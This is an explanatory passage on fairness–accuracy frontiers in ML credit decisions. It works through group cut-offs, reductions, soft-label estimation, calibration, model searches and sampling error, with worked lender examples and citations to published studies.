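The true-positive-rate gap depends only on approvals of people who would repay, so approving someone whose chance of repaying is *p* adds *p* to their group's expected count. Let *r* be the share of all applicants who belong to the group and would repay, which is 0.384 for A and 0.184 for B. The lender should approve people in A when *p* > 1/(2 − λ/*r*) and people in B when *p* > 1/(2 + λ/*r*), using each group's own *r*.

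The most accurate rule approves 87.5% of the repayers in A and 75% of those in B, a gap of 12.5 points. Approving B's 0.4 band closes 8.7 of those points and lowers accuracy by 0.092 points per point closed. Refusing about 24 people from A's 0.6 band closes the rest, at 0.128 points of accuracy per point closed. Accuracy ends at 76.7%, compared with 75.2% for equal selection rates. As a check, λ = 0.128 puts the cut-off at 0.60 in A and 0.37 in B. Equalised odds involves two gaps and needs a separate λ for each, a case that Zeng and colleagues also work out.

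The adverse impact ratio needs an extra step because the method relies on what Zeng and colleagues call a linear disparity measure, in which each approval contributes a fixed amount. The ratio isn't linear, because the effect of one more approval in B depends on how many people in A are approved. But the lender can rewrite any fixed target for the ratio in linear form. A ratio of at least 0.8 means that B's approval rate minus 0.8 times A's is at least zero, so the lender can put a weight on that difference instead. Here the ratio starts at 0.64. Approving B's 0.4 band raises it to 0.79, and also refusing eight people from A's 0.6 band takes it just past 0.8.

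If the lender cares about profit, it starts from the break-even chance of repayment instead of one half. At Hardt and colleagues' cost ratio of 4.6, the break-even chance is 82%, so the lender approves only the 0.9 bands, which are 40% of group A and 20% of group B. Approving people from B's 0.7 band would lose as much profit as refusing 2.72 repayers for each percentage point the gap narrows. Refusing people from A's 0.9 band would lose slightly less, 2.64 per point. So changing only the performance measure can change which first step loses the least, from lending more to group B to lending less to group A.

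### Why the best rules are cut-offs

The derivation covered two metrics. Wilms and Heitz prove more generally that, for a broad family of fairness metrics, every rule on the frontier applies one cut-off per group to the chance of success.

They assume that the decision and the outcome are both yes-or-no, that the decision-maker would approve exactly the people who succeed if it knew who they were, and that it is free to use a different rule for each group. Disparity has to be a single number calculated from the groups' average benefit, where the analyst chooses how much a person gains or loses from each combination of decision and outcome. Those gains may differ between groups but not between members of the same group. Disparities in selection rates and true positive rates fit this definition, as do measures whose goal isn't equality, such as the benefit of the worst-off group. Equalised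 odds doesn't fit, because it takes two numbers.

The proof works by swapping decisions within a group. Suppose a lender approves someone in group A with a 40% chance of repaying and refuses another person in A with a 70% chance. If it swaps the two decisions, A's approval rate stays the same and the expected number of mistakes falls by 0.6. The lender can repeat such swaps until everyone it approves in A has at least as high a chance as everyone it refuses, which means it is using a cut-off. The swaps don't change the gap, because it depends on A only through A's approval rate. Any rule that doesn't use a cut-off in every group is therefore dominated by one that does, which has the same gap and fewer expected mistakes.

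To keep the true positive rate fixed, the swap has to preserve the expected number of approved repayers instead. The lender could refuse seven people with a 40% chance of repaying and approve four with a 70% chance. Both sets contain 2.8 expected repayers, but the first contains 4.2 expected defaulters and the second only 1.2.

Since only cut-offs can be on the frontier, a developer can find it by trying them all. Wilms and Heitz take *M* possible cut-offs for each of two groups. A rule can approve the people above a cut-off, as is usual, or those below it, so there are 2*M* rules per group and 2*M* × 2*M* combinations. The developer calculates performance and disparity for every combination and discards the dominated ones. Their synthetic example used a thousand cut-offs per group, which gives four million combinations. For the lender's six bands, ordinary cut-offs give only 49 combinations,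 of which four remain, with gaps of 25, 15, 5 and 0 points. The combination with no gap has an accuracy of 74.8%, compared with the 75.2% that the lender can reach by approving part of a band.

The grid is more convenient than the λ formula when the fairness metric is unusual, because the developer doesn't have to derive a new formula. It also needs very little data. All the results for the example lender came from twelve head-counts, and Wilms and Heitz note that, in general, the number of people in each group at each level of risk is enough to locate the frontier. A regulator could in principle compute it from two histograms, one for each group, without seeing any applications. But to apply a rule that lies on the frontier, the lender still needs a good prediction for each person.

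A lender can aim for these rules at any stage of building its system. Zeng and colleagues design one method that resamples the training data, another that penalises mistakes differently for each group during training, and a third that moves the cut-offs afterwards.

### When the best rule selects people with lower chances

The grid includes reversed cut-offs because, under some metrics, the optimal rule for one group approves people *below* a cut-off and refuses those above it, as Wilms and Heitz show.

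In their example, the decision-maker gains 1 from approving someone who succeeds and loses 0.5 from approving someone who fails, so without a fairness requirement it approves everyone whose chance of success is above one third. The person approved gains 1 from success and loses 1 from failure. As an example of such a decision, they suggest a medical treatment that saves people who have a disease and seriously harms people who don't. Disparity is the difference between the two groups' average benefit. The groups are the same size, but the second has a higher average chance of success (62.5%, compared with 45% for the first).

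One way to narrow the difference is to refuse people in the second group. If the decision-maker refuses someone who is certain to succeed, it loses 1 unit and the group loses 1 unit of benefit. If it refuses someone with a 60% chance of success, it loses 0.4 units and the group loses only 0.2, so the decision-maker loses twice as much for the same reduction in the difference. It therefore loses least for a given reduction by refusing the people most likely to succeed.

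In this example, the rules on the frontier are ordinary cut-offs when the disparity is 0.18 or more. At 0.18, the rule approves everyone in the second group, including people whom approval will probably harm, and everyone in the first group with a chance above 42%. To reduce the disparity further, the optimal rule starts refusing the second group's strongest candidates. At zero disparity, it performs much better for the decision-maker than the best pair of ordinary cut-offs.

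This can happen when approval harms applicants on average at some chances of success and benefits them at others. It can't happen with the selection-rate gap, because every approval counts the same. Earlier proofs also rule it out for equal true positive rates. A lender could run into it by counting a defaulted loan as a harm to the borrower, which is otherwise sensible.

Metrics based on how reliable the approvals are can have the same effect. Under the example lender's most accurate rule, 80% of the people approved in A repay, but only 77% of those approved in B do, even though every score is exactly right. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, study a requirement called sufficiency, under which the groups must have equal repayment rates among the approved and also among the refused. A single cut-off generally fails this requirement, even with perfect scores.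 They give an exact method for finding the best rule that meets it, and that rule may involve some randomisation.

Cherry-picking means selecting weak candidates from a group over stronger ones in the same group. Favier and Calders (2024) argue in *Cherry on the Cake* that optimisation can produce it without anyone intending it, though researchers have usually attributed it to bad faith, as a way to pass a fairness test with as little real change as possible. A plotted curve doesn't show whether cherry-picking has occurred, so a reviewer should ask for the cut-offs behind each point. A developer who finds cut-offs that favour weaker candidates should consider excluding them from the feasible set, since a firm would struggle to explain to its best applicants why it rejected them.

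### Estimating the limit from soft labels

Real lenders have only estimates of the true chances. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, by Mohit Sharma, Okan Koç and colleagues, turns the λ formula into a procedure for estimating the frontier from a sample. A soft label is a probability, such as 0.7, given to a case in place of a yes-or-no label. The procedure uses each case's soft label and group membership but not its features.

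The developer first splits the list in two, then uses one part to calculate the group shares that go into the cut-offs and the other to calculate the error and the gap that those cut-offs produce. The error and the gap are both simple sums. As in the example, a person with chance *p* counts as 1 − *p* mistakes if approved and *p* if refused.

The developer still has to find the λ that gives a particular gap. Sharma and colleagues prove that for selection rates λ never has to exceed the larger group's population share, which is 0.6 in the example, where A's cut-off reaches 1. Because the gap shrinks steadily as λ rises, the developer can search by bisection, testing the midpoint of the range and discarding the half that can't contain the answer. Suppose the lender wants a gap of 5 points. The first midpoint, λ = 0.3, gives cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.125 and puts group B 30 points ahead, so the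 right value must be lower. The next midpoint, 0.15, gives cut-offs of 0.625 and 0.3125 and a gap of exactly 5 points.

The pseudocode in the appendix has an error. When the gap is still too wide, it lowers the top of the λ range instead of raising the bottom. The paper's statistical guarantees hold for values of λ fixed in advance, but in bisection each value depends on the data. A developer who needs the guarantees can use a fixed grid of λ values.

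Sharma and colleagues tried the procedure on three kinds of soft label. For artificial data drawn from normal distributions in 100 dimensions, they could calculate the true probabilities. For CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, they used the share of about 50 people who gave each answer. No fairness dataset has labels of this kind, so they made one from these photographs, using one division (such as animals against artefacts) as the outcome and another as the group. For the Adult census data, they used the predictions of a logistic regression. Averaged over five runs, their estimated curve had lower error than the fairness algorithms Exp-Grad, OxonFair and Fairret at the same disparity, as a true limit should, and it varied least from run to run.

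The exception was MIFPO, another method for computing the frontier, whose curve for selection rates was lower still in almost every case. Sharma and colleagues reply that MIFPO optimises a substitute objective and so doesn't estimate the true limit. That is plausible, but it can be checked only on the artificial data, because the true probabilities are known only there.

The comparison on Adult is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure calculates error from the soft labels alone, not from actual outcomes. If an overconfident model gives a 95% chance of success to people who succeed 80% of the time, the procedure counts 5 mistakes per hundred people when there will be 20. Its curve would then beat every trained algorithm only because the scores were wrong. Sharma and colleagues call Adult's soft labels noisy and leave a theory for noisy labels to future work.

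The photographs have the opposite problem. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the CIFAR-10H labels to estimate the lowest possible error without any fairness constraint, but the estimate is higher than the error of an existing image model. The likely reason is that the 50 labellers saw shrunken versions of the pictures, which made them less certain than they should have been, while the original labels reflect the full-size versions.

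### When the scores are wrong

The usual safeguard is calibration, which makes scores match actual repayment rates. Near the cut-off, small calibration errors greatly change the estimated loss of accuracy. The lender calculated that approving people in B's 0.4 band loses 0.08 points of accuracy per point of gap. If they actually repay 45% of the time, the loss is 0.04, and if they repay 35% of the time, it is 0.12. The lender can't check the rate because it has always refused these people and has no repayment records for them.

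Ushio and colleagues show that calibration is also not enough. A model that gives everyone the same score, equal to the average rate, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between individuals. Suppose the lender's model gave everyone in A a score of 0.64 and everyone in B a score of 0.46, the true repayment rates of the two groups. From these scores, a developer would conclude that the best possible accuracy is 60%, when it is 78%. They would also conclude that narrowing the gap by one percentage point lowers accuracy by 0.032 percentage points, when the loss is at least 0.08. The developer's results are correct if only an applicant's group is known, but they are far from the limit for the lender's features.

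If a model ranks people correctly but gets the probabilities wrong, the developer can correct them with isotonic calibration. This replaces the scores with observed success rates, adjusted so that they never fall as the original score rises. Ushio and colleagues prove that the lowest possible error estimated from the calibrated scores approaches the true value as the sample grows. For a fairness curve, the developer would have to calibrate within each group, since a score can be right on average and still too low for one group. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports experiments in which adjusting the decisions of calibrated models tended to produce fairer results than adjusting those of uncalibrated ones.

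Chai and colleagues distrust this approach for this reason. They argue that the best possible classifier is very hard to obtain, so frontiers built on estimated probabilities can vary widely. They prefer to study what a given type of model can achieve. A developer who computes the curve from scores can check for this variation by using two or three different models. If the curves differ in how much performance is lost for each further gain in fairness, none of them is a reliable estimate of the limit.

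### Small groups

Estimates are less reliable when a group is small, even if the scores are good. In Sharma and colleagues' guarantee for the selection-rate cut-offs, the required sample grows with the inverse fourth power of the group's share, so halving the share multiplies the sample by 16. With λ = 0.12, guaranteeing a cut-off within 0.01 of its correct value with 95% probability requires about 12,300 people if the group makes up 40% of applicants, and about 3.2 million if it makes up 10%. These are worst-case figures, and a small fraction of each would usually be enough, but smaller groups do need larger samples. The repayment rates within each band are also uncertain, since sampling error alone can easily put the rate for a band of 40 people off by 15 percentage points.

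Fairness also seems to require little loss of accuracy when one group is small. Suppose group B had only 50 of the 1,000 applicants. Each approval would then close 2 points of the gap. Approving someone with a 10% chance of repaying would lose 0.04 points of accuracy per point of gap, half the smallest loss in the original example. The lender could close a 25-point gap for about one point of accuracy by approving a dozen people, each with a 90% chance of defaulting. The curve would be almost flat because those borrowers are a tiny share of the applicants over whom accuracy is averaged. The lender can catch this by checking the cut-offs and the default rate within group B before relying on the slope.

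### When the law forbids separate cut-offs

For a lender that is not allowed to use separate cut-offs, the curve is only an outer limit on what it can achieve. If it must use one cut-off on one score for everybody, it cannot make most of the changes in the example.

The derivation extends to rules between those extremes, which use other features but not group membership. When the lender doesn't know an applicant's group, the effect of an approval on the expected gap depends on how likely the applicant is to belong to each group. At λ = 0.12, the cut-off is 0.50 for an applicant whose features give no information about group, and 0.425 for one whose features suggest a 70% chance of belonging to B. Both fall between the cut-offs of 0.60 and 0.35 that apply when the lender knows the group. Zeng and colleagues derive optimal rules for this situation too.

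Guessing the group reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on how strict the fairness requirement is. In the simulations in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024), rules with and without access to the group had similar error when the requirement was loose. When it was strict, the rules without access did worse, partly because they sometimes mispredicted group membership. The outer curve is therefore most misleading at its fair end, where a regulator is most likely to look.

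A model can still apply separate cut-offs when group membership is removed from its inputs. Wilms and Heitz examined the decisions that Liu and Vicente's algorithm made on the Adult data without access to the protected attribute. They sorted people into 25 bins by estimated probability and counted the favourable decisions in each. At the algorithm's most accurate setting, both groups faced roughly the same cut-off. At a setting with a gap of 5 points, one group's cut-off was lower and the other's was higher, much as the formula prescribes, though the cut-offs weren't sharp. The other features evidently contained enough information about group membership for the algorithm to do this. Wilms and Heitz expect other methods that search for the best trade-offs to do the same, although they have only this one case. If a court regards separate cut-offs as discrimination, it will have to decide whether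 a model that approximates them without using group membership is also discriminatory.

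## Tracing the curve by training many models

A lender that can't set a separate cut-off for each group has to reduce the disparity between groups by changing the score itself. The developer trains many models, measures the performance and disparity of each, and keeps those that no other model dominates. Several methods can steer training towards fairer models, and each can miss part of the frontier.

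### Adding a penalty for disparity

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that turn features into a score, until its prediction error is as small as possible. The developer can add a second term, so that training minimises

prediction error + λ × disparity.

This is the same trade-off that produced the two cut-offs in the six-band example, except that the computer now finds a new score. The developer supplies the training records, including each person's group, and a list of values for λ, each of which gives one model. The lender needs to know people's groups during training but not when using the finished model.

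Most training software lowers the total through many tiny changes to the parameters. A tiny change usually leaves approval rates unchanged, because a decision flips only when a score crosses the cut-off, so the software can't use approval rates to find which changes would narrow the gap. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) therefore describes penalties that use a smooth substitute, such as the difference between the groups' average scores.

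The substitute can be zero while the real gap is large. Suppose half of group A scores 0.9 and half scores 0.3, while everyone in group B scores 0.6. Both averages are 0.6, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves half of A and all of B. The developer should therefore measure the actual gap of every finished model. The choice of substitute also matters. Taufiq and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the best achievable trade-off on four datasets. About 14% of the results from a linear substitute were worse than those intervals allowed, compared with 33% for a log-sigmoid substitute and 3% for a method that estimates the whole distribution of scores.

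Evenly spaced values of λ also don't give evenly spaced gaps. In the six-band example, every λ between 0.08 and 0.12 gives a gap of 15 points, and a value just above 0.12 gives a gap of 5. A developer can start with a coarse list of values and add more between neighbouring models that are far apart.

### One network for every penalty

Training a model for each λ takes a lot of computing time. Taufiq and colleagues trained 40 neural networks per curve at about 100 minutes each, or nearly 67 hours. Their alternative adapts "You Only Train Once", a technique Dosovitskiy and Djolonga published in 2020, to train a single network that takes λ as an extra input. Each training step draws a λ at random and uses it to calculate the penalised total, so the parameters have to work reasonably well for all values of λ. After training, the developer can trace the whole curve by running the same applicants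 through the network with different values of λ.

One such network took about 105 minutes to train, nearly 40 times less than training separate networks in these experiments. Taufiq and colleagues say the reduction is generally at least tenfold. The resulting curves mostly matched those from separately trained networks. As a check, they trained two ordinary networks for each of 12 combinations of dataset and fairness metric. In two combinations, both on the Adult data, an ordinary network achieved a better trade-off than the shared one.

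The mathematical argument that one network can replace many assumes that the network is large enough, which is hard to verify. The technique also doesn't work with decision trees, which many lenders use. A developer who uses it should run the same check, since two extra training runs add little to the total.

### Points that a weighted sum can't find

Both methods minimise a weighted sum of error and disparity, but some models on the frontier don't minimise that sum for any λ. Suppose the first lender could also train a Model X with 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 8 points. Model X would be on the frontier, because Model 2 has a larger gap (11 points) and Model 4 is less accurate (79.0%).

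Moving from Model 2 to Model X loses 0.30 points of accuracy for each point by which the gap shrinks, while moving from X to Model 4 loses only 0.15. X therefore scores better than Model 2 on a weighted sum only if λ is above 0.30, and better than Model 4 only if λ is below 0.15, so no value of λ selects X. As λ rises past 0.24, the best choice jumps from Model 2 to Model 4. On a plot with accuracy on the vertical axis, X lies below the straight line between its neighbours, which means the frontier is non-convex there.

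The lender can find the missing model by capping disparity. The most accurate model with a gap of at most 10 points is X, which makes three fewer mistakes per thousand applicants than Model 4.

The Chebyshev method also recovers it. The developer takes the best accuracy and the smallest gap that any model achieves, here 80.5% and 2 points, and calculates how far each model falls short of each. The developer then weights the two shortfalls, with one point of accuracy counting as much as five points of gap in the table, and picks the model whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest.

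| Model | Accuracy shortfall | Accuracy shortfall × 5 | Gap shortfall | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 9 | 9 |
| X | 1.2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 22.5 |

Model X wins for any weight between 4 and 7.5, and moving the weight outside that range selects the other models in turn. A dominated model can tie with the winner if the larger shortfall is the same for both, so the developer needs a tie-break, such as the smaller total shortfall. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, use a version of this method with a tie-break to balance revenue, equal treatment in decisions, and equal results from those decisions. They chose it because weighted sums can miss good solutions when the set of available rules isn't convex.

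If the lender randomly assigns 40% of applicants to Model 2 and the other 60% to Model 4, the expected gap is 8 points, the same as X's, and the expected accuracy is 79.5%, slightly higher than X's. Failing to find a model like X therefore matters only to a lender that won't assign applicants to models at random.

### Setting a cap on disparity

With a cap, the developer sets the largest acceptable disparity and an algorithm searches for the most accurate model within that limit. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) showed how to do this with ordinary training software. The method, usually called "reductions", is available in the open-source package Fairlearn.

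The procedure first trains a model without any fairness requirement and compares each group's approval rate with the overall rate. If one group's rate is too high, the procedure adds a penalty for approving people in that group and a reward for approving people in the other. It trains a new model with this penalty and reward, measures the rates again and adjusts the penalty and reward. It stops when neither a new model nor a further adjustment would improve the result by more than a set tolerance.

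The charges are applied as weights on the training records. A wrong decision has a loss of 1 before any adjustment. In the six-band example, λ = 0.12 gives a charge of 0.12/0.6 = 0.2 for each approval in group A and a discount of 0.12/0.4 = 0.3 for each approval in group B.

| Training record | Cost if approved | Cost if refused | Better decision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 0.2 | 1 | Approve | 0.8 |
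| Group A, defaulted | 1.2 | 0 | Refuse | 1.2 |
| Group B, repaid | −0.3 | 1 | Approve | 1.3 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0.7 | 0 | Refuse | 0.7 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. Any training program that accepts weighted records can use the table, with no fairness-specific code. If group membership is one of the model's inputs and the model estimates risk exactly, training with these weights makes it approve people in A above 0.60 and people in B above 0.35, the same cut-offs as before. If group membership isn't an input, training finds the best compromise that the other inputs allow.

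The output is a lottery over the models trained along the way. For each applicant, the lender draws one of these models at random and follows its decision. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) explains that allowing such lotteries turns a non-convex problem into a convex one. Since a lottery can reach points between two models, the computer can solve for any cap. But two applicants with identical files may get different decisions.

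A lender that wants a single model can train one for each of a grid of penalties and keep the model with the trade-off it prefers. With two groups and equal selection rates as the goal, Agarwal and colleagues need to vary only one number. With four groups, they would need to vary three numbers for equal selection rates and six for equalised odds. Trying ten values of each number would mean training a thousand models for the first goal and a million for the second, and they say both searches would take too much computation. In their two-group tests, the grid search sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data but did about as well on new data as choosing randomly among several models.

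A developer can also misread the cap as a limit on the gap between groups, when it actually limits each group's distance from the overall approval rate. An information sheet in *BiMi Sheets* (2025) on the AIF360 toolkit's version of the grid method warns that the gap between two groups can be twice the cap. In the six-band example, a cap of 5 points allows group B to be 5 points below the overall rate and group A to be 3.3 points above it, a gap of 8.3 points. If the groups were the same size, the gap could reach 10 points.

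The cap applies to the training data, so the gap among new applicants may be larger, especially if one group is small. The method also can't enforce equal repayment rates among approved applicants, because each model approves a different set of applicants.

The developer can instead set a limit on lost performance and minimise disparity within it. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) use this approach in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* to verify whether a less discriminatory model exists.

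### Searching through settings and features

A developer can also keep the same training procedure and vary its settings, known as hyperparameters, such as the number of decision trees or the speed at which parameters change. In a random search, the developer gives a range for each setting, and the computer draws combinations at random, trains a model with each and records its performance and disparity. An evolutionary search uses earlier results to choose what to try next. It keeps the models that no other dominates, alters or combines their settings, trains another batch and repeats. Either search can also vary the list of features.

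These searches work with any kind of model and any measure, including the adverse impact ratio, because they need only the measured results. But if training ignores disparity, every candidate may be unfair. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, trained a wide range of models to find people at risk of going back to jail. Every model had a substantial racial disparity until they adjusted its cut-offs, so they could not have avoided the disparity by choosing among the original models.

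Lenders have traditionally looked for fairer models by dropping or transforming the features that contribute most to a disparity. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on a national sample of US credit records from 2009 to 2017, using tools from seven technology companies. Dropping a few such features, as companies recommended, significantly reduced predictive performance without significantly improving fairness. One likely reason is that the remaining features carry much of the same information.

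The more automated methods did better and produced a range of models with different trade-offs. Some optimised performance and fairness together. Others used adversarial debiasing, in which a second model predicts each applicant's group from the first model's output, and training penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. Blattner and colleagues suggest that the automated methods did better because they consider more features and include fairness from the start. They caution that their models had less testing and revision than a lender's would, so the size of the trade-offs may differ in practice.

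### Searching across kinds of model

Most searches stay within one family of models, such as decision trees. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose comparing families first, a step that is feasible for organisations with few resources. They trained five kinds of model on 2021 records that US mortgage lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, to predict whether a lender had approved or denied each application. The table gives the size of the difference between white and black applicants on two of their fairness metrics.

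| Kind of model | Equal opportunity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 points | 10 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 5 points | 4 points |
| Single decision tree | 11 points | 17 points |
| Naive Bayes | 14 points | 5 points |
| Random forest (many trees) | 24 points | 43 points |

The random forest was the most accurate, with a median accuracy above 67%, and had the largest disparities on both metrics. Samad and colleagues then simulated a lender with $1 billion to lend. Without race as a feature, the random forest gave the highest expected value of loans but a higher denial rate for black applicants. Naive Bayes with race included gave the lowest denial rate. Adding race as a feature generally reduced denials of black applicants, although a lender may not be allowed to use race.

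The study codes denial, not approval, as the positive outcome, so readers have to check which mistakes each metric counts. Its equalised-odds column also repeats the equal-opportunity figures, though the stated formula would give different numbers (33.5 points instead of 24 for the random forest).

A bigger problem is that the mortgage records contain no data on defaults. The paper assumes that every approved loan was repaid and every denied loan would have defaulted, so "accuracy" here means agreement with lenders' past decisions. The simulation therefore can't show how much money a lender would lose by choosing a fairer model. The paper presents the simulation as a basis for further work.

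Comparing model families also mixes the effect of the model type with the effect of its settings. The study took several settings from an earlier paper, and a random forest with different settings might have had a smaller disparity. Five models give five points, which is enough to choose where to search next but not to draw a curve.

### Choosing on one set of records and reporting on another

Whatever method produces the candidate models, the developer needs three separate sets of records. The developer fits the models on the training set and uses the validation set to choose among them, including setting any cut-offs, discarding dominated models and picking the points to show. The developer then measures the chosen models once on the test set and reports those figures. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, put 60% of their records in the training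 set and 20% in each of the others.

Keeping the validation and test sets separate matters because the model that scores best out of several hundred on the validation set usually does so partly by luck. If Model 4 has a gap of 6 points on the validation set and 7 on the test set, the developer should report 7. A model may also turn out to be dominated on the test set, and the developer should report that too. If the staff choose again after seeing the test results, they have used the test set as a second validation set and need new records for the final test.

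Test records from a later period are better still, because the lender will use the model on future applicants. Rodolfa and colleagues trained models on past data, chose among them and set cut-offs using the next group of people, and measured the results on the group after that. They repeated this at several points in time to see whether the results were consistent.

### The size of the loss in studies before 2025

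Most measurements of the trade-off date from before 2025, and many found small losses. In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on Adult, COMPAS, law students' bar exam results and Dutch census records. Error varied much less than disparity, and almost all the methods they compared could remove most of the disparity with little effect on accuracy. The exception was the Dutch data, where error rose most in relative terms. The task there was to predict who had a prestigious occupation, with sex as the protected attribute.

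Rodolfa and colleagues found even smaller losses in four public programmes with limited places. A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of jail, San Jose in California had too few inspectors for its 4,500 rental properties, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to reach 10,000 students likely to drop out. The fourth case used public data on school projects seeking donations. They measured performance by precision, the share of those selected who had the need, and disparity by the ratio between groups' true positive rates.

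Before any adjustment, the favoured group's true positive rate was 50% higher in the Kansas programme, and the disparity reached 250% among the students. Setting a separate cut-off for each group greatly reduced these disparities in later data and never changed precision by more than one percentage point.

Cruz and Hardt tested whether fairness-aware training has any benefit when each group can have its own cut-off. They trained 11,000 models across six datasets, most of them from US census surveys, using 20 combinations of model type and fairness method. They took the model with the most accurate underlying score and varied its cut-offs by group. The resulting curve matched or beat every other model on every dataset, within the margin of error. The reductions method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary boosted trees it was built on.

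This appears to contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who found that moving the cut-offs sometimes gave more errors than their own method. Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers usually adjusted cut-offs until error rates were exactly equal, while the rival methods left some disparity and so kept more accuracy. The methods also often started from different models, and a method can look better just because it started from a better model.

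To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each fair model by choosing the group cut-offs that made it as accurate as possible, regardless of fairness, so that they could compare the underlying scores directly. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate score came from a model trained with a fairness method, which they take to mean that the method had produced better scores. Some fairness methods even achieved higher test accuracy than ordinary training, possibly because they used much more computing time.

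They advise training the most accurate model available and then adjusting the cut-off for each group. This advice applies to tabular data and equalised odds, the setting they tested, and only where the law allows decisions to depend on group membership. A lender that must apply the same cut-off to everyone still needs the training methods.

Taufiq and colleagues found that the accuracy lost by reducing disparity depends heavily on the data. On Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, their networks could nearly eliminate disparity even at high accuracy, but this was much harder on COMPAS. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, disparity rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%, whereas on Adult the selection-rate gap grew gradually. They conclude that setting a single disparity limit for all datasets makes little sense.

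### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on credit has studied how to improve the score as well as constrain it. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study by the non-profit FinRegLab, compared logistic regression with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Zhao and Cochran trained both on credit bureau data, with and without information from applicants' bank accounts, and tested them on US accounts opened in 2018 and 2019.

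| Model | AUC | Approved at a 3% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit data | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, credit and bank data | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| XGBoost, credit data | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| XGBoost, credit and bank data | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Prediction improved for every racial, income and credit-history group examined, though a gain for every group doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between groups. These comparisons suggest that a lender with an old model may be able to adopt a fairer one and still predict better than it does now, although they don't measure the loss from a fairness requirement. For example, if a new method raised the accuracy of all the first lender's models by 2 points, Model 4 would reach 81.0%, above the old baseline's 80.5%. It would still be 1.5 points behind the best new model, so the developer should report both differences.

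Zhao and Cochran's sample included few applicants with little or no credit history and leaned towards people with good credit and higher incomes. They expect that bank data would have helped more in a broader sample, but couldn't test this.

Outside lending, Bian and colleagues applied their three-way method in 2026 to Belgian motor insurance records and an entrepreneurship training programme. They report that it made both decisions and results fairer but modestly reduced revenue.

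### Why small and large losses can both be right

Studies disagree partly because they go different distances along the curve. The first lender's last 4-point cut in its gap reduces accuracy ten times as much as its first, so a researcher who measured only one of these cuts would call the loss negligible or steep depending on which one it was.

Studies also start from different baselines, and a firm that replaces a dominated model may lose nothing. The loss also depends on the fairness metric. In Hardt and colleagues' credit-score calculation, requiring equal approval rates reduced profit far more than requiring equal true positive rates.

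The number of available loans can matter as much as any of these. Suppose the six-band lender has money for only 200 loans and has 320 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, 240 in group A and 80 in group B. If it chooses 200 of them at random, it will approve about 150 from A and 50 from B, which gives true positive rates of 35% and 24%. If it approves 135 from A and 65 from B instead, both rates are about 32%. In either case, 180 of the 200 borrowers are expected to repay, so equal opportunity doesn't reduce expected repayments. When the same lender had money for everyone above its cut-off, closing the true-positive-rate gap lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.7%.

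Rodolfa and colleagues studied programmes with many more people in need than places. Such a programme can swap people near its cut-off for others with almost the same risk. But a bank that already lends to every applicant it expects to be profitable can approve more people only by lending to applicants it expects to lose money on.

The same loss can also matter more to one organisation than another. One percentage point of precision on the Kansas list is 5 people out of 500. For a bank that decides on a million applications a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 10,000 more wrong decisions.

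## Separating a real cost from sampling noise

A developer measures accuracy and disparity on a sample of people, and another sample would give slightly different figures. Neighbouring models on a frontier often differ by no more than that variation. In the first lender's table, Model 2 made 198 mistakes on 1,000 applicants and Model 3 made 201, a difference too small to show that Model 2 is more accurate. Before relying on the slope of a curve, the developer has to work out which differences between neighbouring models would appear again in another sample.

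### What 1,000 people can show

The six-band lender's first step is to approve the 40 people in group B's 0.4 band. This closes 10 points of the gap and lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, from 78.0% to 77.2%. These figures assume the lender knows people's chances of repaying. Suppose instead that it has to estimate the loss by testing the old and new rules on people whose outcomes it has on record.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for each accuracy figure, whatever the model or population. In a sample of *n* people, the measured accuracy is within √(ln(2/α)/(2*n*)) of the true accuracy with probability at least 1 − α. At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), the margin is 4.3 points with 1,000 people and 1.4 points with 10,000. Both margins are larger than the loss, but 10,000 people may still be enough to detect it.

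But the two rules make the same decision about 96% of people. If a sample contains many applicants who are hard to predict, both rules do worse and the difference between them hardly changes. Only the 40 people per thousand whom the rules treat differently affect the comparison. Each of them has a 60% chance of defaulting. Approving one adds a mistake if they default and removes one if they repay. The standard error of the difference in accuracy, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is therefore √((0.04 − 0.008²)/*n*). A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table assumes an estimate of exactly 0.8 points.

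| People tested | Margin for each accuracy figure | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | 0.6 points | −0.4 to 2.0 points |
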